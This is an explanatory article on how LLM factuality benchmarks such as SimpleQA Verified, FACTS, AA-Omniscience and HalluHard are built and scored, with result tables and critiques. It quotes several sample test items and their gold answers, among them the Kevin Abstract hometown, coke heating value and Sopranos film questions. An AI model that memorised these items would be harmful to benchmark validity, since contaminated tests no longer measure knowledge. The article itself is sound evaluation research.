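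The new version grades numerical answers less strictly. One model, when asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, answered 2,111,532. The original grader marked this wrong because the reference answer is 2,111,578, a difference of 46. The new version generally accepts answers within about 5% for very large numbers and 1% for medium ones, but still requires an exact match for small counts. The 5% margin is generous for a question that asks for an exact number, but sources often differ by more than 46 visitors.

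These repairs made the test easier, so the researchers finally removed 73 questions that leading models could all answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same F1 on the revised set as on the original, but the revised set had fewer duplicates and faulty answers.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified, and what declining does to them

Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.3% accuracy, followed by o3 with 51.6% and GPT-5 with 50.9%. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that can search answer almost every question correctly, so the benchmark measures memory only when they have no tools.

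Accuracy can understate what a cautious model knows. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of the questions correctly, but it declined 64.5% of them. It was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. This doesn't show that the two models knew equally much, because Claude presumably attempted the questions it found easiest. It may have known some of the answers it withheld, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

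Epoch AI, a research group that runs *SimpleQA Verified* independently, changed its method in August 2026 because its scores partly measured how willing a model was to guess. It now tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the new instruction, the average rate of declining across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired its older scores. The new ones are closer to a measure of what a model can produce when pressed, but are less informative about what it would tell a user who hadn't asked for a guess.

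Epoch AI also suspects that the test was in the training data of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Contamination works slightly differently in a test of memory, because a model that has memorised the answer to a published question does, in a sense, know that fact. But the 1,000 questions are supposed to be a sample of everything a model might know, and if it has trained on them, its score no longer indicates how much else it knows.

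### How Google built FACTS Parametric

Cheng and colleagues wanted to test facts that people care about, so they collected questions that reflect the interests of many users. Most popular questions are about famous subjects and are too easy, so they picked the least common topics from this collection. Language models then filtered out unsuitable questions, including those with several parts, those with more than one right answer, and yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. The answer also could not change over time, so "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable because it names the year.

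Gemini 2.5 Pro then used web search to find a provisional answer to each question, and Cheng and colleagues kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. This requirement makes it likely that the fact was in every model's training data.

Cheng and colleagues then had five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, try to answer the questions from memory. They dropped every question that any of the five got right, to keep the benchmark hard for stronger models. They used open-weight models because the leaderboard ranks commercial ones, and removing every question GPT-5 could answer, for example, would have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

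At this stage, an answer counted as "right" only if it matched Gemini's provisional answer. If Gemini had made a mistake, all five models would probably disagree with it, and the faulty question would pass the filter as a hard one. It is therefore important that people checked the questions after the filtering.

Three annotators examined each question. They checked the answer against the whole web, not just the page Gemini had found, and rejected it if reliable sources disagreed or none confirmed it. They also had to identify a Wikipedia page that supports the fact. An annotator could propose a small correction to fix a question, and a new annotator then decided whether to keep the corrected version.

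Many of the final questions read like search engine queries. One is "kevin abstract hometown", about an American rapper, and the answer is Corpus Christi, Texas. Another is "triphosgene boiling point (°C)", about a chemical compound, and the answer is 206, with 203 to 206 accepted. A third, "cristian mijares record", fits the rules less well because the answer, a boxer's 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, is three numbers instead of a single fact, and a boxer's record can change until he retires.

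### Results in late 2025

The table shows seven of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The last column is calculated by subtraction, so it includes the few answers that the judge couldn't grade.

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 77.0 | 22.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 63.6% | 60.9 | 33.6% |
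| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6 | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7 | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 29.9% | 47.4% | 39.0 | 36.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 32.8 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 24.2 | 16.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest accuracy. GPT-5 mini was near the bottom, but it gave the fewest wrong answers in the table because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. Someone who wants as many answers as possible would choose Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5 mini might be acceptable to someone who can look things up and mainly wants to avoid false information.

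A newer model isn't always better at answering from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer about half as often as the older Claude 4.1 Opus, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The extra attempts led to many more wrong answers but no more right ones overall.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

In the image tests, some models knew a fact but could state it only when the question named the subject. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that a similar failure is common with text alone.

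One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it text like that which would surround the fact in training, without the answer, and had it complete a statement or answer a question. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without that context, in different wordings and in both directions. If a page says that A is B, the answer to a direct question is B and the answer to a reverse question is A.

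Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they failed on only 11% to 12%. In models trained to reason this way, reasoning recovered roughly 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly, compared with only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts and only occasionally lets them work out new ones.

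Rare facts were stored almost as often as popular ones but were much harder for models to recall. Reverse questions were also harder, unless the model could choose from a list of answers. The harmonica question in FACTS Parametric may be a reverse question. Its supporting Wikipedia page is about the player, Tommy Morgan, so a model that learned the fact there would have seen his name before the theme song. The question reverses that order by giving the theme song and asking for the name.

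The 95–98% may be somewhat too high, because a passage about someone who grew up in Texas makes a Texan town easier to guess, even for a model that never stored the town. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, so models may have stored a smaller share of specialised knowledge. But the gap between storage and recall is large enough to matter when interpreting a closed-book score. The score measures what a model can retrieve from a particular wording, with or without time to reason, and the model may have stored a good deal more.

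### AA-Omniscience and professional knowledge

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests facts that people need at work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains because the work depends on precise facts, professionals there increasingly use language models, and together they account for 44% of US wages.

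An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and then revised or discarded the weak ones. One draft asked which case had addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since that tests knowledge of a web page rather than programming. The agent also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

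Automation makes it much cheaper to add topics and keep the questions current. But it also means GPT-5 shaped every question, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could favour related models. The questions are also limited to English, and many of the sources are American or British.

The grading has a fourth category, "partially correct", for answers that are nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. An instruction before each question also says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which is the opposite of Epoch AI's instruction. Accuracy on the two tests therefore measures different behaviour as well as different facts. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience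 Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. By late 2026, models had improved so much that some of the questions were too easy to be useful. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which replaced those questions and the ones it had already published. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. The new version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

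Easy questions can't separate the leading models, because a question they all answer correctly adds the same amount to every score. Faulty questions become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong. These errors would account for about one in 20 misses for a model that misses 61% of the questions, but one in seven for a model that misses 21%. Much of the difference between two good models could then come from errors in the test.

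Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79%, about twice the best score a year earlier. The questions have changed, but easier questions probably don't explain the improvement, because models scored two points lower on average on the new version's index.

Artificial Analysis also released a new public sample of questions. In its comparison across 86 models, scores on the sample were almost identical to scores on the private questions, partly because the company had calibrated the sample to match. The comparison is still useful as a baseline, because a model that later does much better on the public questions may have trained on them.

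### Popular facts or professional ones

Google DeepMind calls the FACTS Parametric questions "trivia style", while Jackson and colleagues wanted to avoid "trivia style" questions. There are reasonable arguments for both approaches.

The main advantage of testing popular facts from Wikipedia is that wrong answers are easier to interpret. A model that gets Kevin Abstract's hometown wrong probably failed to learn or recall it, whereas one that gets the heating value of coke wrong may not have had the right technical table in its training text. But the questions left in FACTS Parametric are only loosely "popular", because Cheng and colleagues picked the least common topics and removed every question that five models could answer.

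One reason to test models on professional facts is that a mistake about a legal provision, for example, usually matters more than one about the theme song of a detective series. Jackson and colleagues also argue that models need knowledge even when they can search, because a model that doesn't understand an acronym won't know what to search for. This is a good reason to test background knowledge, but it applies less well to many of their questions. A model can look up how many Btu a ton of coke yields (24.8 million) without remembering it, and most engineers would look it up too.

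The choice of facts seems to make a large difference to the results. GPT-5 beat Claude 4.1 Opus by 22.5 points in accuracy on FACTS Parametric, but by only about 3 points (39% to 36%) on AA-Omniscience. The tests also differ in their instructions and in how their makers filtered the questions, which may explain part of the difference. Claude declined to answer more often on FACTS, but that doesn't explain the larger gap, because GPT-5 was still 17 points ahead when each model was scored only on the questions it attempted.

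## How is factuality tested when a model can search the web?

A chatbot with a search tool can look up facts such as the heating value of coke. To test how well it does this, researchers need questions that it can't already answer from memory, and there is no sure way to find them. Cheng and colleagues note that a question is certain to require search only if the answer is missing from the model's training data but present in the search results. Every model has different training data and a different cutoff date, when its training text ends. One model might need to search for the result of an election in early 2025, while another could answer from memory.

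FACTS Search, the search test in the FACTS suite, uses questions that models are unlikely to answer from memory. Some are about obscure subjects that seldom appear in training text. Others require several facts in sequence, and a model is less likely to remember all of them than any one. For example, a model with a 70% chance of remembering each of three unrelated facts would remember all three only about a third of the time.

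### Four ways to make a question hard

The benchmark has 1,884 questions in four subsets. People wrote the 328 questions in the Hard Tail subset. They were told to ask for information that is hard to extract from the web, either because no single search gives the answer on its first page of results or because no page states it word for word. They also checked that Gemini 1.5, the public version at the time, failed each question even with search.

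One Hard Tail question asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching the top. A model might start by searching for "most followed Instagram account 2017". The search tool returns text, which the testing software adds to what the model has already read. The model finds the name Selena Gomez. (Instagram's own account had more followers, but the question asks for a person.) It then searches for her albums and has to exclude four of them, three because she made them with her band and *Rare* because it came out in 2020. This leaves *Stars Dance* and *Revival*, so the answer is two. A model that counted every album it found would get the question wrong even though both searches had worked.

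Wiki Two-Hop is the largest subset, with 932 questions. Each began as a simple question about an obscure subject, taken from the opening summary of a Wikipedia article. An automated step then replaced the subject's name with a description from the Google Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things and their relations. One question asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases, to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978 (October). The model has to identify the drug from its code, which few models are likely to have memorised, before it can look for the date.

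Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method by changing "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" to "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The example also shows that the method can make a question ambiguous, because Ono married three times and her husbands were not all born in the same city.

Gemini wrote the 268 questions in Wiki Multi-Doc by combining information from several Wikipedia articles. Cheng and colleagues picked one article, collected related ones, and dropped those that were too similar to it or too distant. Gemini then wrote a question that required the first article and at least one of the others. Another model removed questions that made no sense on their own or whose answers the articles didn't support. Cheng and colleagues also dropped every question that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search.

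The question about the birth years of three Olympic boxers belongs to this subset, and its answer, the sum of those years, is 5821. A model has to identify the three boxers and find each one's birth year. If it had a 95% chance of getting each of these six steps right, it would reach the correct sum only about 74% of the time. A wrong sum doesn't show which step failed.

The last subset, KG Hops, has 356 questions made by chaining relations in the Knowledge Graph. For example, "films that actor X appeared in" and "publication date of film X" combine into a question about the date of the actor's first film. One question in the benchmark is which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The creator is David Chase, and the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*, a 1972 horror film that a model would miss if it looked only at his better-known work.

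Automated methods produced 83% of the questions, and some are rather artificial, such as one asking for the sum of three boxers' birth years. Answering these takes steps similar to those needed for multi-search questions that people do ask, such as which of two medicines was approved first. The artificial questions are probably better evidence of how well a model can carry out a multi-step search than of how often it will answer an ordinary user correctly.

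### Checking the questions and removing the easy ones

Three people independently checked every question and its gold answer. They used Google to confirm the answer, looked for other answers that could also be correct, and judged whether the answer was likely to change in the next five years. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers all three marked as correct, unique and stable. The uniqueness check should exclude questions like the one about Ono's spouse. The Instagram question passes the stability check because it specifies 2017.

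Finally, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster Gemini model, could answer without search. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that other models need search too. Flash answered only 31% of the questions in FACTS Parametric, compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro may well be able to answer some of the remaining search questions from memory. Testing every model on these questions with search switched off would show how many each can answer that way. The difference between a model's Search and Parametric scores doesn't show this, because the two tests use different questions.

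The choice of Flash is also a little surprising, because it is on the leaderboard, and Cheng and colleagues had avoided filtering with leaderboard models for the memory test. Flash came last of the 15 models, with 60.0%. The filter may have contributed, since it removed every question Flash could answer without searching. It clearly didn't hold back the whole Gemini family, because Gemini 3 Pro came first.

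An early trial suggests that access to search is not enough to answer these questions. Cheng and colleagues tested the Gemini models available at the time on the Wiki Two-Hop questions. Accuracy was 30% without search and only 38% with it.

### Why every model gets the same search tool

All models in FACTS Search use the Brave Search API, which lets software send queries to the Brave search engine. They get the same description of the tool and decide when to use it. Google DeepMind explains that sharing a tool separates the test of the models from each company's own retrieval settings. If Gemini used Google's search engine and GPT-5 used another, a difference in their scores could come from the search engines. With a shared tool, the difference is more likely to come from how well the models split a question into steps, word their queries, pick relevant results and decide when to stop searching.

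The disadvantage of testing every model with Brave is that almost nobody uses a chatbot this way. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have their own search system, and FACTS Search doesn't measure how good those systems are. A model may also be less skilled with Brave than with the tool its developer trained it to use. Gemini 3 Pro's score therefore reflects its performance with Brave, and the Gemini app with Google's search could do better or worse.

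Even when models share a search tool, web pages change and disappear, so a model tested in June may see different results from one tested in January. The answers to the 890 public questions are also online. A model could in principle find the answer key while searching, which would inflate its score even if developers hadn't trained it on the key. The 994 private questions avoid this problem as long as they stay private.

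### Results and the number of searches

The table shows eight of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in late 2025. The share of wrong answers is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy | Not attempted | Attempted accuracy | Wrong answers | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% | 11.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 85.5% | 13.2% | 4.28 |
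| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% | 19.3% | 4.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 88.2% | 9.9% | 3.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 22.5% | 87.5% | 9.6% | 3.97 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.3% | 20.9% | 85.0% | 11.8% | 4.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% | 24.6% | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 21.5% | 76.5% | 18.5% | 3.38 |

Claude 4.5 Opus was more than 10 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy because it declined to answer many more questions. It gave slightly fewer wrong answers, and when the two models answered, they were correct about equally often.

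Small models did much better on the search test than on the memory test. GPT-5 mini was 40 points behind GPT-5 on the memory questions but only 10 points behind on the search questions. Searching can apparently make up for much of what a model doesn't remember, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

The number of searches is a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 all averaged between 3.3 and 3.4 searches per question, but Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 20 points higher on accuracy than the other two. Grok 4 Fast searched more than any other model and got about two thirds of the questions right.

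Gemini 3 Pro may have needed fewer searches than other top models because it had the best memory of the 15, which may have let it skip a step. For example, a model that can name the creator of *The Sopranos* from memory can go straight to a list of his films. Gemini 3 Pro may also have worded its queries better, or stopped as soon as it had an answer while other models double-checked theirs. The average number of searches doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether a model searched more on questions that were hard for it, or whether it used what it found.

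The search count is more useful for estimating how much time, and usually money, the searches take. Gemini 3 Pro made about 4.0 searches for every correct answer, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 85.6% on FACTS Search. This is less than two points above Gemini 3 Pro's score, and the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so the newer model may not be any better at searching.

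### HalluHard: checking whether the cited source supports the claim

FACTS Search grades only a short final answer. Chatbots that search usually write several paragraphs with links to sources, and users often ask follow-up questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to test this kind of conversation. According to its *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the chatbot answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation has three answers.

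The instructions tell the chatbot to cite a source for every factual claim, at the point where it makes the claim. Outside coding, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field to limit costs and sampled up to five cited claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per field. A judge model with web search then checks each claim in two steps:

- **Reference grounding:** the cited source exists, and the details of the citation are correct.
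- **Content grounding:** the source fully supports what the chatbot wrote about it.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For the second check, the system downloads the full source, including PDFs, instead of relying on a search engine's short extract.

The leaderboard page gives an example in which the SimpleQA paper is cited for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, so the claim passes the first check. But SimpleQA's question writers had to choose questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim fails the second check. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

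Under the instructions for legal cases, a citation with the wrong year or page fails even if a lawyer could easily tell which case it refers to. A claim that the source only partly supports also fails. But a claim doesn't count as a hallucination if the judge can't open the source for technical reasons, and neither does a statement that the chatbot would need to check. For coding, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains even one invented package, import or function. The coding rates are therefore shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims.

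Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. They used each company's own search tool with its default settings, which is closer to how people use these models than a shared tool would be. However, a difference between the two models' results could come from the search tools.

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
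| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot on research and medical questions, where Claude's rate fell by almost two thirds. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Claude's rate on coding were slightly higher with search. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that search did harm, but it certainly didn't bring a large improvement in those two cases.

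Even with search, about 30% of the claims in Claude's answers on research and medicine failed the check, which tests whether a particular source supports everything the model attributed to it. Only 10% of Claude's answers on FACTS Search were wrong. The two results are consistent because FACTS Search compares a short answer with a known fact, so a true claim with the wrong source attached would still pass.

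### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the results of the two checks separately.

| Model | Failed reference check | Failed content check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Without search, the models often cited papers that don't exist or got the details wrong. Search fixed most of these errors, because titles and authors are easy to find online. The remaining errors were mainly in content. With search, GPT-5.2 got 94% of its references right, but about half of its claims went beyond what the sources supported.

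One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They could find that a paper existed and perhaps read its summary, but not check the details. The judge could open the PDFs, so it could find errors that the models couldn't detect.

This may also explain why Claude did better than GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is usually an ordinary web page that a model can read in full. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from citing sources that are easier to represent correctly, and it doesn't mean that Claude reads research papers more accurately. Someone who needs the original study might prefer GPT-5.2's sources, provided they check the claims themselves.

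### How errors carry over between turns

In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own mistakes because it rereads the whole conversation before each answer. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

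These repeats show that some errors carry over, but they probably don't explain the whole increase, since almost 80% of GPT-5.2's incorrect references did not reappear, and the share was even higher for the other models counted. Follow-up questions may also require more specific details, which are harder to get right.

In coding, the rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model less opportunity to make things up. A benchmark with one question per conversation, such as FACTS Search, cannot measure either effect.

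### Do results without search still matter?

Only two of the 17 model setups in HalluHard's main results could search the web. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links its search tool returned. The open-weight models had no built-in search.

There is a good case for ignoring the other 15 results, because major chatbots can now search. Asking a model for exact citations from memory is also somewhat artificial, since a careful researcher wouldn't cite a paper that way either. For someone who uses a chatbot with search to find medical guidelines, Claude's rate of 29% with search is far more relevant than its rate of 86% without it. Fan and colleagues recommend web search for questions about niche facts, since new ones keep appearing and no model can have learned them all.

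A search tool helps only if the model uses it, which requires the model to recognise that it doesn't know something. Fan and colleagues tested a related ability with 350 short questions about obscure real things and invented ones. The questions covered, for example, the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented artwork. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented works and papers than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real work, which leads it to guess even though it knows too little to answer correctly. A model with a search tool could make the same misjudgement and answer without searching.

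The legal cases are another reason to keep the results without search. Without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on these cases was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. With search and the default reasoning setting, it was 35.6%. So for this model and this field, more reasoning helped more than search did. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% regardless of how much it reasoned, so the finding may not apply to other models.

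Results without search also still matter for programs that run a model offline, for example in a hospital that doesn't allow its data to leave the building. For most other uses, results with search are the better guide. HalluHard's main comparison includes them for only two models, which is a real weakness.

### Harder searches and fresher facts

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, makes the search much harder. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are difficult to find but easy to check. The question writers started from a fact and described it with vague clues. In one question, the model must find a paper presented at a certain conference between 2018 and 2023, whose first author had studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking one paper takes a few minutes, but there are thousands of candidates.

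In OpenAI's original tests, GPT-4o with browsing solved about 2% of BrowseComp questions, while Deep Research, an agent trained to browse for long periods, solved about 52%. BrowseComp therefore depends heavily on persistence, whereas models in FACTS Search averaged fewer than five searches per question. OpenAI was still promoting browsing in 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement described the new model as being at the forefront of it. But a model that can find an obscure conference paper may still misreport its findings, which is the kind of error HalluHard tests for.

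In tests on fast-changing facts, the gold answers go out of date. FreshQA, a 2023 benchmark of 600 questions, groups them by whether the answer never changes, changes over several years or changes within a year. It also includes questions with a false premise, which the model has to point out. The researchers have to keep updating the gold answers, or the test would start to mark correct answers as wrong. Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots required similar upkeep.

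Search should help most with facts that change over time, but only if the model takes dates into account when it finds both an old page and a new one. The answers in FACTS Search are stable, so the benchmark barely tests this ability.

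## How is an answer checked against a supplied document?

Unlike a web page, a document that a user pastes into a chat doesn't change. The grader can read exactly what the model read, so the facts don't go out of date and no search engine affects the result. The answers are hard to check because they are long. FACTS Grounding, the document test in the FACTS suite, has no gold answers or rubrics, so a judge model has to compare the whole answer with the document.

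### The document, the instruction and the request

In each task, the order to use only the document comes in a system instruction, which the model receives before the user's request.

In one task, the document is about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how these robots work and how they might affect the people who do the job now. The model's training data surely includes a lot about automation and jobs, but its answer must use only what this document contains. Another document compares how US federal appeals courts have interpreted a budget rule on medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" A model could mistakenly give another court's conclusion from the same document.

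Some instructions also set a format. In a task about economic systems, the user only wants to know which famous economists the document mentions, but the instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. The document is about 900 tokens long. A model that runs out of material after one bullet point may well fill the other two from memory, which makes its answer fail.

Outside annotators wrote the requests and took the documents from the web. According to Google DeepMind, 29% of the tasks are medical, 22% legal, 19% about the internet and technology, 18% financial and 11% about retail. About three in five requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarise them. The longest documents have 32,000 tokens, but the mean is about 2,500, or roughly 1,600 words. The score therefore mostly reflects performance on documents the length of a magazine article, and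 a lawyer with a 60-page contract should be careful about relying on it.

Jacovi and colleagues left out creative writing, mathematics, complex reasoning, analysis of a text's tone or its author's intentions, and questions that need expert knowledge. Google DeepMind explains that such requests could test reasoning as well as grounding. If a model reads two revenue figures correctly but miscalculates the growth between them, its answer is wrong even though it kept to the document. Creative requests pose a different problem because a story based on a document is supposed to contain things that the document doesn't.

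These exclusions make a failure easier to interpret, but they also remove some of the tasks people most want a chatbot to do with a financial report. Jacovi and colleagues also dropped documents that text-recognition software had made unreadable when converting them from PDFs, although users often upload bad scans.

### Four labels and one verdict

Jacovi and colleagues wrote several prompts for the judges. Two of the three original judges labeled each sentence of the answer, using a prompt that explains the labels with an example about fruit. In the example, the answer has four sentences and the document has two: "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits."

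| Sentence in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported | The document states it |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | The document gives their colour as yellow |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | The document doesn't mention prices |
| Enjoy your fruit! | No attribution needed | It makes no factual claim |

An answer fails if even one of its sentences is labelled contradictory or unsupported. The fruit answer would still fail if the colour of the bananas were corrected, because of the remark about prices. Bananas usually are cheaper than apples, but under its prompt, the judge may not use knowledge of the world "unless it is truly trivial".

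For each supported sentence, the judge has to copy out the passage that supports it. A person who doubts the verdict can then check the passage without reading the whole document.

The label for sentences that need no attribution covers greetings, questions, disclaimers and opinions. Without it, an answer could fail for including a greeting. Opinions can be hard to label. For example, "bananas are the better buy" is an opinion that also implies something about prices, so two judges could reasonably label it differently.

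Contradictions and unsupported claims count equally against the model, although they are different mistakes. A contradiction means that the model misread the document or ignored it. An unsupported claim may be true and even useful, and the model's only fault is adding it when told not to. The published accuracy combines the two, so it doesn't show which mistake a model tends to make.

Each judge passes or fails a model's answers, and the model's final score is its average pass rate across judges. A separate check also fails answers that don't properly address the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental was the first leader. On the public tasks, the judge Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.4% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 84.8% and GPT-4o passed 77.4%. With the private tasks included, its average across judges was 83.6%.

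The current version averages the pass rates of two judges rather than taking a vote, so an answer that only one of them passes counts as half right. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0% could mean that both judges passed the same 69% of its answers, or that both passed only 38% and disagreed about the rest. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but reading the score as "69% of answers contain no errors" assumes more agreement between the judges than the average can show.

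### One error among twenty claims

An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 0 under the FACTS rule and 95% under claim-by-claim scoring like FActScore's.

The two rules can also rank two models differently. Suppose two models each write ten answers of 20 claims, and each makes ten errors in total. The first model makes one error in every answer, while the second makes all ten in a single answer. Both models score 95% when each claim is scored separately, but under the all-or-nothing rule the first scores 0% and the second 90%.

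I expect most people who use answers without checking them would prefer the second model, because nine out of ten of its answers are entirely right.

 Someone who plans to verify each claim anyway has less reason to care how the errors are spread.

The all-or-nothing rule is also practical because graders don't have to count claims. "The robot weighs 90 kilos and uses suction cups" could be one claim or two, so graders who split sentences differently can get different percentages of supported claims for the same answer. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer with any unsupported part fails, however the grader divides it.

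The rule's main drawback is that it magnifies small differences between models. If every answer made 20 claims and errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69% would correspond to about 98.2% of its claims being supported, and Grok 4 Fast's 43% to about 95.9%. A difference of about two points in the share of supported claims would then produce a 26-point difference in scores. Real answers vary in length and their errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only rough illustrations, but a score of 43% doesn't mean that most of what a model writes is unsupported.

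FActScore rewards short answers, and later versions of claim-by-claim scoring try to fix this. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use one called F1@K on LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a judge checks them against Wikipedia passages. The score combines two numbers:

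precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall@K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Agnimo and colleagues set K at 32. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 95% and a recall of 59%, so it scores 73%. An answer with only five claims, all of them supported, would get a perfect FActScore but an F1@32 of 27%.

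A quota of claims makes sense for an open request to write about a topic. It fits document tasks less well, since a complete answer about what one court concluded may need only four or five claims, and a model shouldn't have to pad it to reach a quota of 32.

### Were the documents in the training data?

The documents come from the web, so many of them may be in models' pretraining data. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

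They point out that the requests and instructions were new, even if the documents weren't, and that people often ask new questions about old documents. This is a good argument, but it has weakened. The 860 public requests have been online since December 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, and only the 859 private requests are still new.

A model that scores higher on the public tasks than on the private ones may have had such training, but a gap of several points can also arise by chance or because one half suits the model better. In the original results, averaged across the three judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% on the public tasks and 70.9% on the private ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% and 76.9%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private tasks. Google had not yet published the requests, so the Claude models can hardly have trained on them.

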